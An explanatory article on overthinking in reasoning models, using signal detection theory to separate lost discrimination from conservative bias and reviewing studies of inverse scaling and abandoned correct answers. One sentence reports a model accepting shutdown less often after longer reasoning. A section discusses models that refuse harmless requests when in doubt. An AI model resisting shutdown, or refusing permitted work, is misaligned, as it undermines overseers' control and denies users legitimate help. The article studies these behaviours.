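# Overthinking in reasoning models: when longer chains of thought reduce recall or introduce conservative bias

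## What do overthinking, recall and conservative bias mean?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before it gives its final answer. The extra text usually makes answers more accurate, above all on problems that take several steps, such as proofs and programming tasks. It can also make them worse. Overthinking is reasoning that runs past the point where it helps. It may replace a right answer with a wrong one, make answers less consistent, or tip a model towards refusing. In a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as harmful and harmless messages, it may also cost recall: the share of the cases worth catching that the model does catch. (Recall in this sense has nothing to do with memory. The ability to remember facts goes by the name of factual recall.)

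A classifier can lose recall because it has become more cautious about flagging cases, or because its scores no longer distinguish real cases from false alarms. Only the first is conservative bias. Telling the two apart requires a few terms from the psychology of perception, and care about what researchers switch on and off when they compare a model with and without its chain of thought.

### Switching thinking on and off

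*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers make such models, usually in two stages. They first fine-tune an ordinary language model on written-out solutions so that it learns the format. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts of its own and training reinforces whatever led to answers that a program could verify. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize length.

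To find out what the chain of thought contributes, researchers run the same model with thinking on and with thinking off. Some open models have a switch for this. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training one model on examples with thoughts and examples without. The examples without thoughts kept an empty thinking block, so a developer can turn thinking off by inserting an empty block before the answer.

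Other models reason by default and have no such switch, so researchers improvise ways to turn reasoning off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) fills the thinking block in advance with one sentence saying that the thinking is finished. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) places empty thinking tags at the start of the output. These methods are not always equivalent to a real off mode. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and video as well as text, compares empty thoughts with official off modes. The two prompts differ slightly for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, and these models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video with an empty thought than in their official off mode. A study that relies on empty thoughts may therefore underestimate what a model can do without thinking.

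This comparison is often impossible with the leading commercial models because users cannot turn off their reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject any request to disable thinking. OpenAI offers reasoning effort settings from "none" to "max" and lists classification among the common uses of "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept that setting. Google Cloud does not let users turn off thinking for Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

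The length of the reasoning can still be adjusted, and this field calls it reasoning effort whether the control is a named level or a token budget (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic describes its effort levels as soft guidance and its token limit as strict. Researchers with access to open models mostly impose strict limits. They stop the thought after a fixed number of tokens, append the marker that ends it, and make the model answer from what it has. *S1Arena-MM* cuts the same thought at budgets from 0 to 2,048 tokens, and the model never sees the budget. Two studies that both report "less thinking" can mean rather different things, because a thought cut at 128 tokens may break off in the middle of a step, while a model set to low effort writes a short thought and finishes it.

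### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise test for when surplus reasoning does harm. It splits a chain of thought into steps, cuts it off after each step, and appends a fixed closing phrase to force an answer. The model has reasoned enough at the first step where the forced answer is correct, and everything after that step is overthinking. If the final answer is still correct, the overthinking is merely wasteful, or "verbose"; if the final answer is wrong, it is harmful. The harmful-overthinking rate on a test is the share of all questions on which a model reaches a correct forced answer at some step but ends on an incorrect one.

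If a twenty-step solution reaches the right answer at step four, stopping there would save sixteen steps. In the harmful case, where the later steps lead to a wrong answer, stopping would also keep the right one. Nobody can apply this test while the model is running, because finding the step where the right answer first appears requires the answer key. The test also counts lucky guesses as correct answers, so a model that guesses the right option early and then reasons its way to a wrong one is counted as having abandoned a correct answer.

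This test is too coarse for a classifier because it measures only whether an answer is right. The harm from a classifier's mistakes depends on which kind they are and how confident the classifier was.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Suppose a moderation model checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. An answer of "yes" means "unsafe". Each message has one of four outcomes.

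| | Model answers "unsafe" | Model answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 90 caught (true positives) | 10 missed (false negatives) |
| 900 harmless messages | 90 false alarms (false positives) | 810 passed (true negatives) |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless messages that the model wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is only 50%, since 90 of the 180 flags are mistakes. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the model labels correctly, is 90%. Recall and FPR each use only one row of the table, so they do not depend on how common harmful messages are, but precision does. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages and the same recall and FPR, precision would be 90%.

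Each yes or no usually comes from a score. Chegini and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning (if it does any), append the beginning of an answer in a fixed format, and read off the probabilities of the two possible next words, "Safe" and "Unsafe". They then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a token score between 0 and 1. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. This is the only option for some commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists token log-probabilities among the things to remove from a request whenever reasoning is on.

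The decision threshold, 0.5 by default, is the score above which a case counts as positive. Raising it reduces the number of flags, so FPR and recall both fall, or one falls and the other stays the same. Recall at 1% FPR is the recall when the threshold is high enough that the model flags at most 1% of the negatives, which in the example means 9 harmless messages instead of 90. Chegini and colleagues argue that this measure is closer to what operators need than accuracy at 0.5. A filter that flags 10% of harmless requests blocks legitimate work for many users, and a factual-error detector with the same FPR causes correct answers to be rewritten needlessly.

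### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study faint sounds and lights, gives a way to calculate how much a stricter threshold should reduce recall. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Each case produces some amount of evidence. Positive cases produce more on average than negative ones, but the amounts vary, so the two distributions overlap. The observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold. Performance depends on how far apart the distributions are and where the threshold is.

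The first quantity is discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"). Many papers call it sensitivity, a word that medicine uses for recall. The second is the criterion, written c. Both follow from the hit rate H, which is recall, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the FPR:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve below which that proportion lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. A c of 0 means the cut-off lies midway between the two distributions and favours neither answer. A positive c means the observer demands more evidence than this midpoint requires before answering yes. Conservative bias means the cut-off is set too high, so the observer answers yes less often than the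 evidence warrants.

The moderation model has 90% recall at 10% FPR, so its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and its c is 0. If the operator raises the threshold until the FPR is 1%, z(FPR) becomes −2.33 and d′ stays the same. This makes z(H) 2.56 − 2.33, or about 0.24, which corresponds to a recall of about 59%. The model now misses 41 harmful messages instead of 10, although it separates harmful from harmless messages exactly as well as before. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, because most messages are harmless and it now passes 891 of them.

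That calculation assumes that both distributions are bell curves of the same width, which Stanislaw and Todorov warn is often doubtful. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small language models on factual questions, using the probability of each answer as the evidence, and found that the distribution for correct answers was wider than the one for incorrect answers in all 42 conditions. Moderation is a different task, but an example shows how much unequal widths could matter. If the curve for harmless messages were 0.6 times as wide as the curve for harmful ones, the same tightening from 10% to 1% FPR would leave recall at about 74% instead of 59%. The simple formula would then give a rise in d′ from 2.56 to 2.98, even though only the threshold had changed. Small differences in d′ between two settings with very different FPRs therefore deserve little weight.

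### Two ways to lose recall

Recall can drop from 90% to 59% because the model requires more evidence before it labels a case positive (a higher criterion) or because it has become worse at distinguishing positive cases from negative ones (worse separation). Recall alone does not show which.

| | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Higher criterion, same separation | 59% | 1% | 2.56 | 1.04 |
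| Worse separation, same FPR | 59% | 10% | 1.52 | 0.52 |

In the bottom row, the harmful messages look more like harmless ones, so the model misses more of them but raises just as many false alarms. c also rises, even though the threshold is the same, because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint has moved. Anyone who looked only at recall and c would conclude that the model had become more conservative. The unchanged FPR and lower d′ show that it has instead become worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

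When the FPR must stay below 1%, recall depends on the separation among the highest-scoring cases, and d′ computed at the default threshold may not change at all when that separation does. Suppose the ten highest-scoring harmless messages score about 0.80 with thinking off and about 0.99 with thinking on, and all other scores stay the same. At a threshold of 0.5, these messages are false alarms both times, so accuracy, recall, FPR, d′ and c are identical. But if the 1% limit allows only nine false alarms, the threshold must rise from about 0.80 to about 0.99, and the model misses every harmful message that scores in between. Polarisation, the crowding of scores near 0 and 1 with few in between, causes this problem whenever some of the errors end up at the extreme. No answer changed in this example, and if the model was wrong about those ten messages at every step, the test that Caldarella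 and colleagues propose would detect no overthinking.

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. When the criterion is too high, the operator can lower the threshold without retraining and accept more false alarms. When the separation is worse, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so the scores have to improve. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies that industry adopted would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. Cacioli makes the same distinction for language models. A model that cannot discriminate needs better training data or a better architecture, while one that discriminates well but expresses its confidence badly needs recalibration.

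### Two meanings of caution

In signal detection, "conservative" means reluctant to answer yes, so what it implies depends on what yes stands for. A moderation model that is conservative about answering "unsafe" lets harmful messages through. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) study models that must decide whether to act. Yes here means "act", so a model with too conservative a criterion refuses harmless requests.

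People would call both of these models cautious, but they make opposite errors. An assistant that refuses whenever in doubt is conservative about acting but very liberal about flagging danger, because each refusal in effect labels the request dangerous. As a detector of danger, it would have high recall and many false alarms. In the formulas, making "safe" the positive answer instead of "unsafe" leaves d′ the same and changes the sign of c. The moderation model with 59% recall therefore has a c of +1.04 as a detector of harmful messages and −1.04 as a detector of harmless ones.

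Two models with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of errors. Dong and colleagues compare two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should and refrains when it shouldn't. Averaged over these two kinds of example, their accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64. However, gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it is needed, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it has no use. The models distinguish the two kinds of example about equally well, so on this test gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

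## Does accuracy fall as the chain of thought gets longer?

The term overthinking entered this field through *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which tested several models on the sum of 2 and 3. Reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the sum 13 times in a single 901-token response, although the first solution took only 39 tokens. On three sets of mathematics problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote two to four solutions per response. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was already correct.

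The reasoning models were about as accurate as conventional ones on the easy problems and more accurate on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where QwQ scored 93.0% and two conventional models scored 75.4% and 86.8%. Their overthinking was therefore wasteful rather than harmful. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists five later studies that found an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the length of the chain, peaks and then falls. Hu and colleagues also note that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones, but this alone does not show that length reduces accuracy.

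### Hard questions produce long chains

Hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers, so length and error would be correlated even if length did no harm. Chen and colleagues report that QwQ averaged 742 tokens and 96.9% accuracy on elementary-school word problems, and 2,408 tokens and 93.0% accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy is lower where the chains are longer, but the obvious reason is that MATH-500's competition problems are harder.

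The same correlation can support opposite diagnoses. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that wrong responses on difficult benchmarks contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought. Wang and colleagues called this underthinking, because the models dropped each approach before following it far enough.

Sorting questions by difficulty only partly solves the problem. Hu and colleagues describe research in which chain length often reflected how close a problem was to the training data rather than how much computation it required. A puzzle that a person labels as easy may therefore still be unfamiliar to the model.

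*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the reasoning in 15,282 responses from 15 open models. Among the text-only models, responses that expressed doubt were 13.9 percentage points less likely to be correct than those that did not. To control for problem difficulty, the researchers also compared eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems. In this comparison, responses from the thinking version of Qwen3-4B that expressed doubt were 0.6 points more likely to be correct, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Responses with self-correction, which also makes chains longer, were 12.4 points more likely to be correct in the full collection and 26.7 points more likely in the same-problem comparison. The two samples cover different models and tasks, so difficulty may not explain the whole change. Nyandwi and colleagues also warn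 that these differences are not causal effects, since a model may correct itself because it is already on the right track.

Researchers have several ways to hold the question constant while the reasoning varies:

- They can force the model to think for different lengths of time about the same question. Difficulty then cannot explain the result, but the model may be thinking for longer than it ever would by itself.
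- They can sample several responses to the same question and compare the short ones with the long ones. This keeps the reasoning natural. However, one attempt may run long because the model got stuck on that attempt, in which case the length is a symptom of the error.
- They can run the same model with thinking on and off. This shows whether thinking helps overall, though not how much of it is too much.

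### Forced length and natural length

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used both of the first two methods on nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025. To force length, they told each model to use all of a given token budget or, for OpenAI's models, set the effort to low, medium or high. To study natural length, they set no budget, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Each point on the curve averages the responses at one rank, such as the shortest, across every question in the test.

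Researchers built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to reduce accuracy. In the simplest, the model counts two objects, such as an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probability statements or Python code placed before the question. The answer is always 2. In another, the model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using facts such as sleep, stress and hours of study. The third consists of zebra puzzles, logic grids in which the model works out from a list of clues who lives where or does which job.

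| Task | Longer reasoning when forced | Longer reasoning when natural |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability statements | Worse: all three Claude models. Near-perfect throughout: OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3. Better: Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B. No clear trend: DeepSeek R1 | Worse: all three Claude models, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1. Near-perfect: o3-mini, o3 |
| Counting, with Python code | Worse: all three Claude models, Qwen3-32B. Better: the three OpenAI models. Flat: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Worse: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4. Little or no clear change: the rest |
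| Predicting grades, no examples given | Worse: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1. Better: Qwen3-32B. No clear trend: the rest | Worse: Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini. No clear trend: the rest |
| Zebra puzzles | Better: all three Claude models, o3-mini. No clear trend: the rest | Worse: all nine models |

The best evidence that length itself causes errors comes from the Claude models on the counting tasks. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractors were probability statements, and to about 80% when they were code. With the probability statements, all three Claude models became less accurate under both methods. This also happened in a further test where they were told they need not use their whole thinking budget, so the instruction to keep thinking cannot fully explain the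 decline.

DeepSeek R1's results show why both methods are necessary. When the question included five probability statements as distractors, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest natural responses and 30% for its longest. This was the largest drop in the study, but forcing R1 to think for longer did not reproduce it. The longest responses may have been the ones in which R1 had already started to work on the distractors.

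The zebra puzzles give even stronger reason to doubt that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy. All nine models did worse in their longer responses when they set the length themselves, but four did better when the researchers made them think for longer, and none of the other five clearly declined. (The study's main text describes a decline for DeepSeek R1, but its appendix calls the trend flat to noisy.) Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when left to themselves than when given a reasoning budget. It is at least as plausible that failed attempts are longer because the model runs into contradictions and keeps reasoning. Either explanation would account for what the researchers found when they read the responses, which was that the shortest ones worked through the clues systematically, while the longest ones kept testing hypotheses and second-guessing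 earlier deductions.

Forcing the length of thinking also has weaknesses. The budgets only loosely controlled how long the model thought. The condition without thinking also used a different prompt, which told the model to answer directly, so comparing no thinking with a little thinking isolates the effect of length less well than comparing two budgets.

In the grade task, hours of study were the best guide to real grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours when it answered without thinking. With longer reasoning, they followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Sleep and stress could plausibly affect a grade, and a long analysis leaves more room to bring them in. Giving the models eight or sixteen examples of other students and their grades eliminated most of the effect, although o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning.

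OpenAI's models were less susceptible to distractors but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question describes a room in which two people probably share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but the model only has to give the number of rooms. Adding irrelevant material made o3 more accurate on such questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that this material hid the resemblance, so o3 no longer applied an elaborate solution to a trivial question.

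The same study found that accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks as reasoning grew longer. The researchers designed their tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but provide little evidence of how often it does.

They also tested attitudes rather than accuracy, and most of the results were flat or noisy. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with short reasoning and 47% with longer reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%.

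### Thinking past the natural stopping point

A more extreme way to force a longer chain of thought is to prevent the model from ending it. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced the marker that ends a model's thought with the word "Wait", so the model kept reasoning. They repeated this several times per question, with three small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

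The best-known result comes from the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. By default, the model used an average of 385 thinking tokens and answered 82.2% of the problems correctly. With longer chains of thought, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on two harder test sets. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain the decline, because the questions stayed the same.

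In normal use, this model if anything stops too early rather than overthinking, since it scored highest at nearly three times its natural length. It scored lowest at more than 40 times that length, on problems that a schoolchild can solve in a few lines. There is no evidence that the model would write that much about them without the repeated interruptions.

Ghosal and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by the spread of the model's answers. Suppose that answers lie along a line and that the model's answers form a bell curve. The reward for an answer is highest at the correct point and falls away on either side, also in a bell shape. If *s* is the spread of the answers, *r* the width of the reward curve and *d* the distance between their centres, then

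average reward = 1/√(2π(s² + r²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + r²)))

A wider spread changes this in two ways. The exponential term grows, because more answers reach the region around the correct one. The fraction in front shrinks, because the answers thin out everywhere. The reward is highest when s² + r² equals d². An example with r = 1 shows both effects:

| Spread of answers (s) | Average reward if the centre is off by 2 | Average reward if the centre is correct |
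|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.357 |
| 1.7 | 0.121 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.078 |

Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain from extra thinking an illusion, because extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which can raise accuracy without any better reasoning. When the answers cluster around a wrong one, a little more variation produces the correct answer more often, but a large amount does not. When they already cluster around the correct answer, more variation only lowers accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for several independent chains and a majority vote instead.

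To test this account, they sampled many final answers after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the natural length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy rose 1.5 percentage points as entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12, but had fallen to 78.3% when entropy reached 3.0, compared with 83.2% at the natural length.

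These measurements support the explanation of the fall better than the explanation of the rise. A model that scores 82.2% on GSM-8K usually has the right answer already, so most questions belong in the right-hand column of the table, where more spread can only hurt. To raise overall accuracy by five points, the extra spread would have to correct many of the wrong answers while spoiling few of the right ones. Rechecking that catches some careless mistakes would produce the same gain, and entropy measurements can't distinguish it from the effect of extra spread. Real mathematical answers also don't lie along a line on which near misses earn partial credit.

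*The Deterministic Horizon* summarizes another explanation for the inverted U, from Wu and colleagues, in which every step carries some risk of error, depending on the step's difficulty. If each step is right 99% of the time and no error is repaired, a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step chain only 37%. Wu and colleagues also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself traces the errors to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues link extended reasoning to models abandoning answers that were already correct.

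Reasoning models sometimes repair their errors, so assuming that they never do is too pessimistic. Nyandwi and colleagues looked at responses to MATH-500 problems in which their judge had detected at least one flaw in the reasoning. Thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of these cases, compared with 17.8% for models without reasoning training. Extra steps can therefore introduce new errors or correct earlier ones, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

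### Tasks that reward quick recognition

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognize later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six kinds of task where this happens to humans.

Liu and colleagues tested models on strings of letters generated by hidden rules. The model sees 15 strings that follow the rules and must decide whether a new one does too. Half of the new strings do, so guessing gives 50%. On 440 of these problems, GPT-4o answered directly and scored 94.0%, while the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. This gap of 36.3 points is the study's headline figure. However, the researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute, and the gap also reflects every other difference between the two models.

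Comparisons within one model are more informative, and they show smaller losses. On the full set of 4,400 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it was prompted to think step by step. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7% and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.9% to 57.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. However, these were conventional models, not models trained to reason.

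Step-by-step thinking also hurt all six models tested on recognizing faces, and it slowed learning when the labels contained exceptions to a general rule. Results on the other three kinds of task were mixed. For example, models generally became better at spotting logical inconsistencies, perhaps because they have knowledge of formal logic that most human participants lack. The parallel with human overthinking therefore helps identify risky tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict whether step-by-step thinking will hurt a model.

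In work from 2026, Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar loss in models trained to reason. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, thinking models scored 54.1% and ordinary instruction-tuned models scored 58.4%. The instruction-tuned models did better even though they skipped necessary steps more often, in 34.2% of responses compared with 20.3% for the thinking models. The researchers say this is because the test rewards fast recognition of an argument's form. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and were trained separately, so the 4.3-point gap could also reflect differences in their training. The thinking models were more accurate on four of the study's six benchmarks.

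Whether extended thinking helps can depend on the type of question, even within one subject. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase, where the first intuition was sometimes right.

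*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models failed more often when they reasoned longer on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what other people know or believe. Question difficulty could explain this correlation, since harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. But limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures, which makes it more likely that the extra reasoning contributed to them. Performance was best with a moderate amount of reasoning that adapted to the question.

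The cleanest recent comparison concerns palindromes. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B the same 800 strings with thinking on and off, and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when the prompt contained no examples and hurt when it contained some, so testing only one of these prompts could have led to either conclusion. Larni and colleagues suggest that on an easy task the chain of thought adds variation that does more harm than good, but this does not explain why the examples matter so much. Gemma4-31B, the other model they tested in both modes, performed almost the same with thinking on or off on the easier tasks, including this one.

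With four examples, the drop in accuracy came entirely from lower recall. Qwen missed 37 of the 400 palindromes with thinking off and 91 with thinking on, so recall fell from 90.75% to 77.25%, while false positives went from one to none. This looks like a conservative bias against answering "palindrome", but the same figures could also come from a model that had become worse at recognizing palindromes and answered "no" whenever its check failed. The false positive rate can't distinguish the two explanations because it was almost zero in both modes, so a stricter criterion could hardly have lowered it. Nor can d′, which has no finite value with thinking on because there were no false positives.

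Losses from thinking did not end with the first generation of reasoning models, since they also appear in Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model. It is less clear whether they persist in the leading commercial systems. The main experiments on length, by Gema and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues, used models from 2025, and Larni and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. To find out whether the result extends to the commercial models of late 2026, researchers would need to test one model on the same questions at several effort settings, using both tasks with distractors and the standard benchmarks on which longer reasoning did no harm.

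## Do models abandon correct answers when they keep thinking?

An accuracy curve averages over many questions, so it can stay flat while many individual answers change. Suppose a moderation model checks 50 harmful and 50 harmless messages. If someone stops it early, it labels 35 of each correctly. If it thinks to the end, it misses 11 of the harmful messages it had caught and corrects 12 of its false alarms, so its accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%.

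| | Stopped early | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 35 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Harmless messages passed | 35 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 71% |
| Recall | 70% | 48% |
| FPR | 30% | 6% |

Accuracy rises by one point, but 23 of the 100 answers have changed and the model now misses more than half of the harmful messages. Researchers have to follow each question through the chain of thought to detect such changes.

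### Forcing an answer midway

As in the test for harmful overthinking, researchers usually cut the chain at several points, make the model answer at each, and compare those answers with its final answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut after every sentence, close the thinking block and append the opening words of an answer. Caldarella and colleagues cut at line breaks and add a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". Zhou and colleagues check every 500 tokens up to 16,000, and insert "Wait" if the model would otherwise finish before using its budget.

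Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed an average of 7.15 times per chain on mathematics problems with numeric answers. In many cases, the answer changed back within three sentences. When the researchers ignored answers that did not persist, the average fell to 1.64. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 3.59 to 0.61. A study that counts every change will therefore report several times as many reversals as one that counts only lasting changes.

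Caldarella and colleagues repeated their analysis of one model on one benchmark with different random seeds, answer-extraction models and closing sentences to interrupt the reasoning. The step at which each question first received a correct answer stayed similar, although changing the closing sentence affected it more than changing the seed did.

A forced answer is what the model would give if stopped at that point, so it is the right measure of whether stopping would have helped. It is weaker evidence that the model had settled on that answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares forced answers with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. In two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the two methods gave similar results. In smaller models distilled from R1, the probe became more accurate as the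 chain went on, while the forced answers hardly improved. This may be because the forcing prompt is text the model would not have written itself. If so, a forced answer can be wrong when the model's activations already indicate the right one. One of the two models Zhou and colleagues tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, is within the size range where this gap appeared.

A probe also does not settle whether a model has abandoned a correct answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals of what the final answer will be from signals that the model is about to write one.

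How early the final answer becomes available depends heavily on the task. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to general-knowledge questions, the probe that Boppana and colleagues trained predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence at every step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 67% of questions. By contrast, the model in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) had the right answer after its first step in fewer than 5% of the trials it eventually got right.

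Averages across tasks can therefore mislead. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries overall. It made a lasting change on about 1% of queries in a task that involved picking a tool from a list, but on 76.5% of mathematics problems. These figures also include changes from wrong to right, which are the purpose of having a model think. In one response that Boppana and colleagues describe, R1's reasoning initially favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3 at step 38 and corrected the answer.

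### Reversals at different thinking budgets

Zhou and colleagues set out to count the changes in each direction. They tested R1-32B and another open model, s1-32B, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. At each budget, they compared the model's answer with its answer 500 tokens earlier. These are their published figures for R1-32B:

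| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Changes from wrong to right | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 87 | 52 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 67 | 58 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 11 | 83 |

Based on the study's accuracy figures, each additional 500 tokens of thinking added about 3.2 percentage points of accuracy between 500 and 2,000 tokens, but only 0.25 points between 8,000 and 12,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, each additional 500 lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. The whole decline from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens is 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. For s1-32B the decline is 1.8 points, or about one problem. The drop on GPQA-Diamond is a little larger. R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions out of 198.

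The study's best-known claim concerns the other two columns. Zhou and colleagues report that changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right from about 7,000 tokens onwards, and by more than seven to one by 16,000 tokens. These counts cannot be correct as described. Each row supposedly covers all the changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, so lower rows cover shorter stretches and their counts should never rise, but the right-to-wrong count rises from 38 to 83.

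The counts also contradict the accuracy column. The row for 8,000 tokens has 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, a net loss of 18 correct answers out of 60. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by 30 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but it rose by 1.1. The rows can't each cover only the latest 500 tokens either, because 60 problems can't produce 83 changes from right to wrong in a single step. The claim that further thinking does more harm than good beyond 7,000 tokens therefore has no usable support, and accuracy in the same study kept rising until 12,000 tokens.

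To check whether forcing had caused the decline, the researchers examined 312 responses in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy was 52.1% for responses of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000, close to the figures for forced chains. But the shorter and longer responses were to different problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the model tends to write more when it is uncertain, so difficulty could again explain the gap.

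The study's best evidence of real reversals is a sample of 80 changes from right to wrong that Zhou and colleagues read by hand. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 tokens it had decided that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a second valid method and made a mistake in carrying it out. In the remaining 10, the text deteriorated into repetition. Models clearly do abandon correct answers, but these 80 cases can't show how often.

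### How often a correct answer is lost

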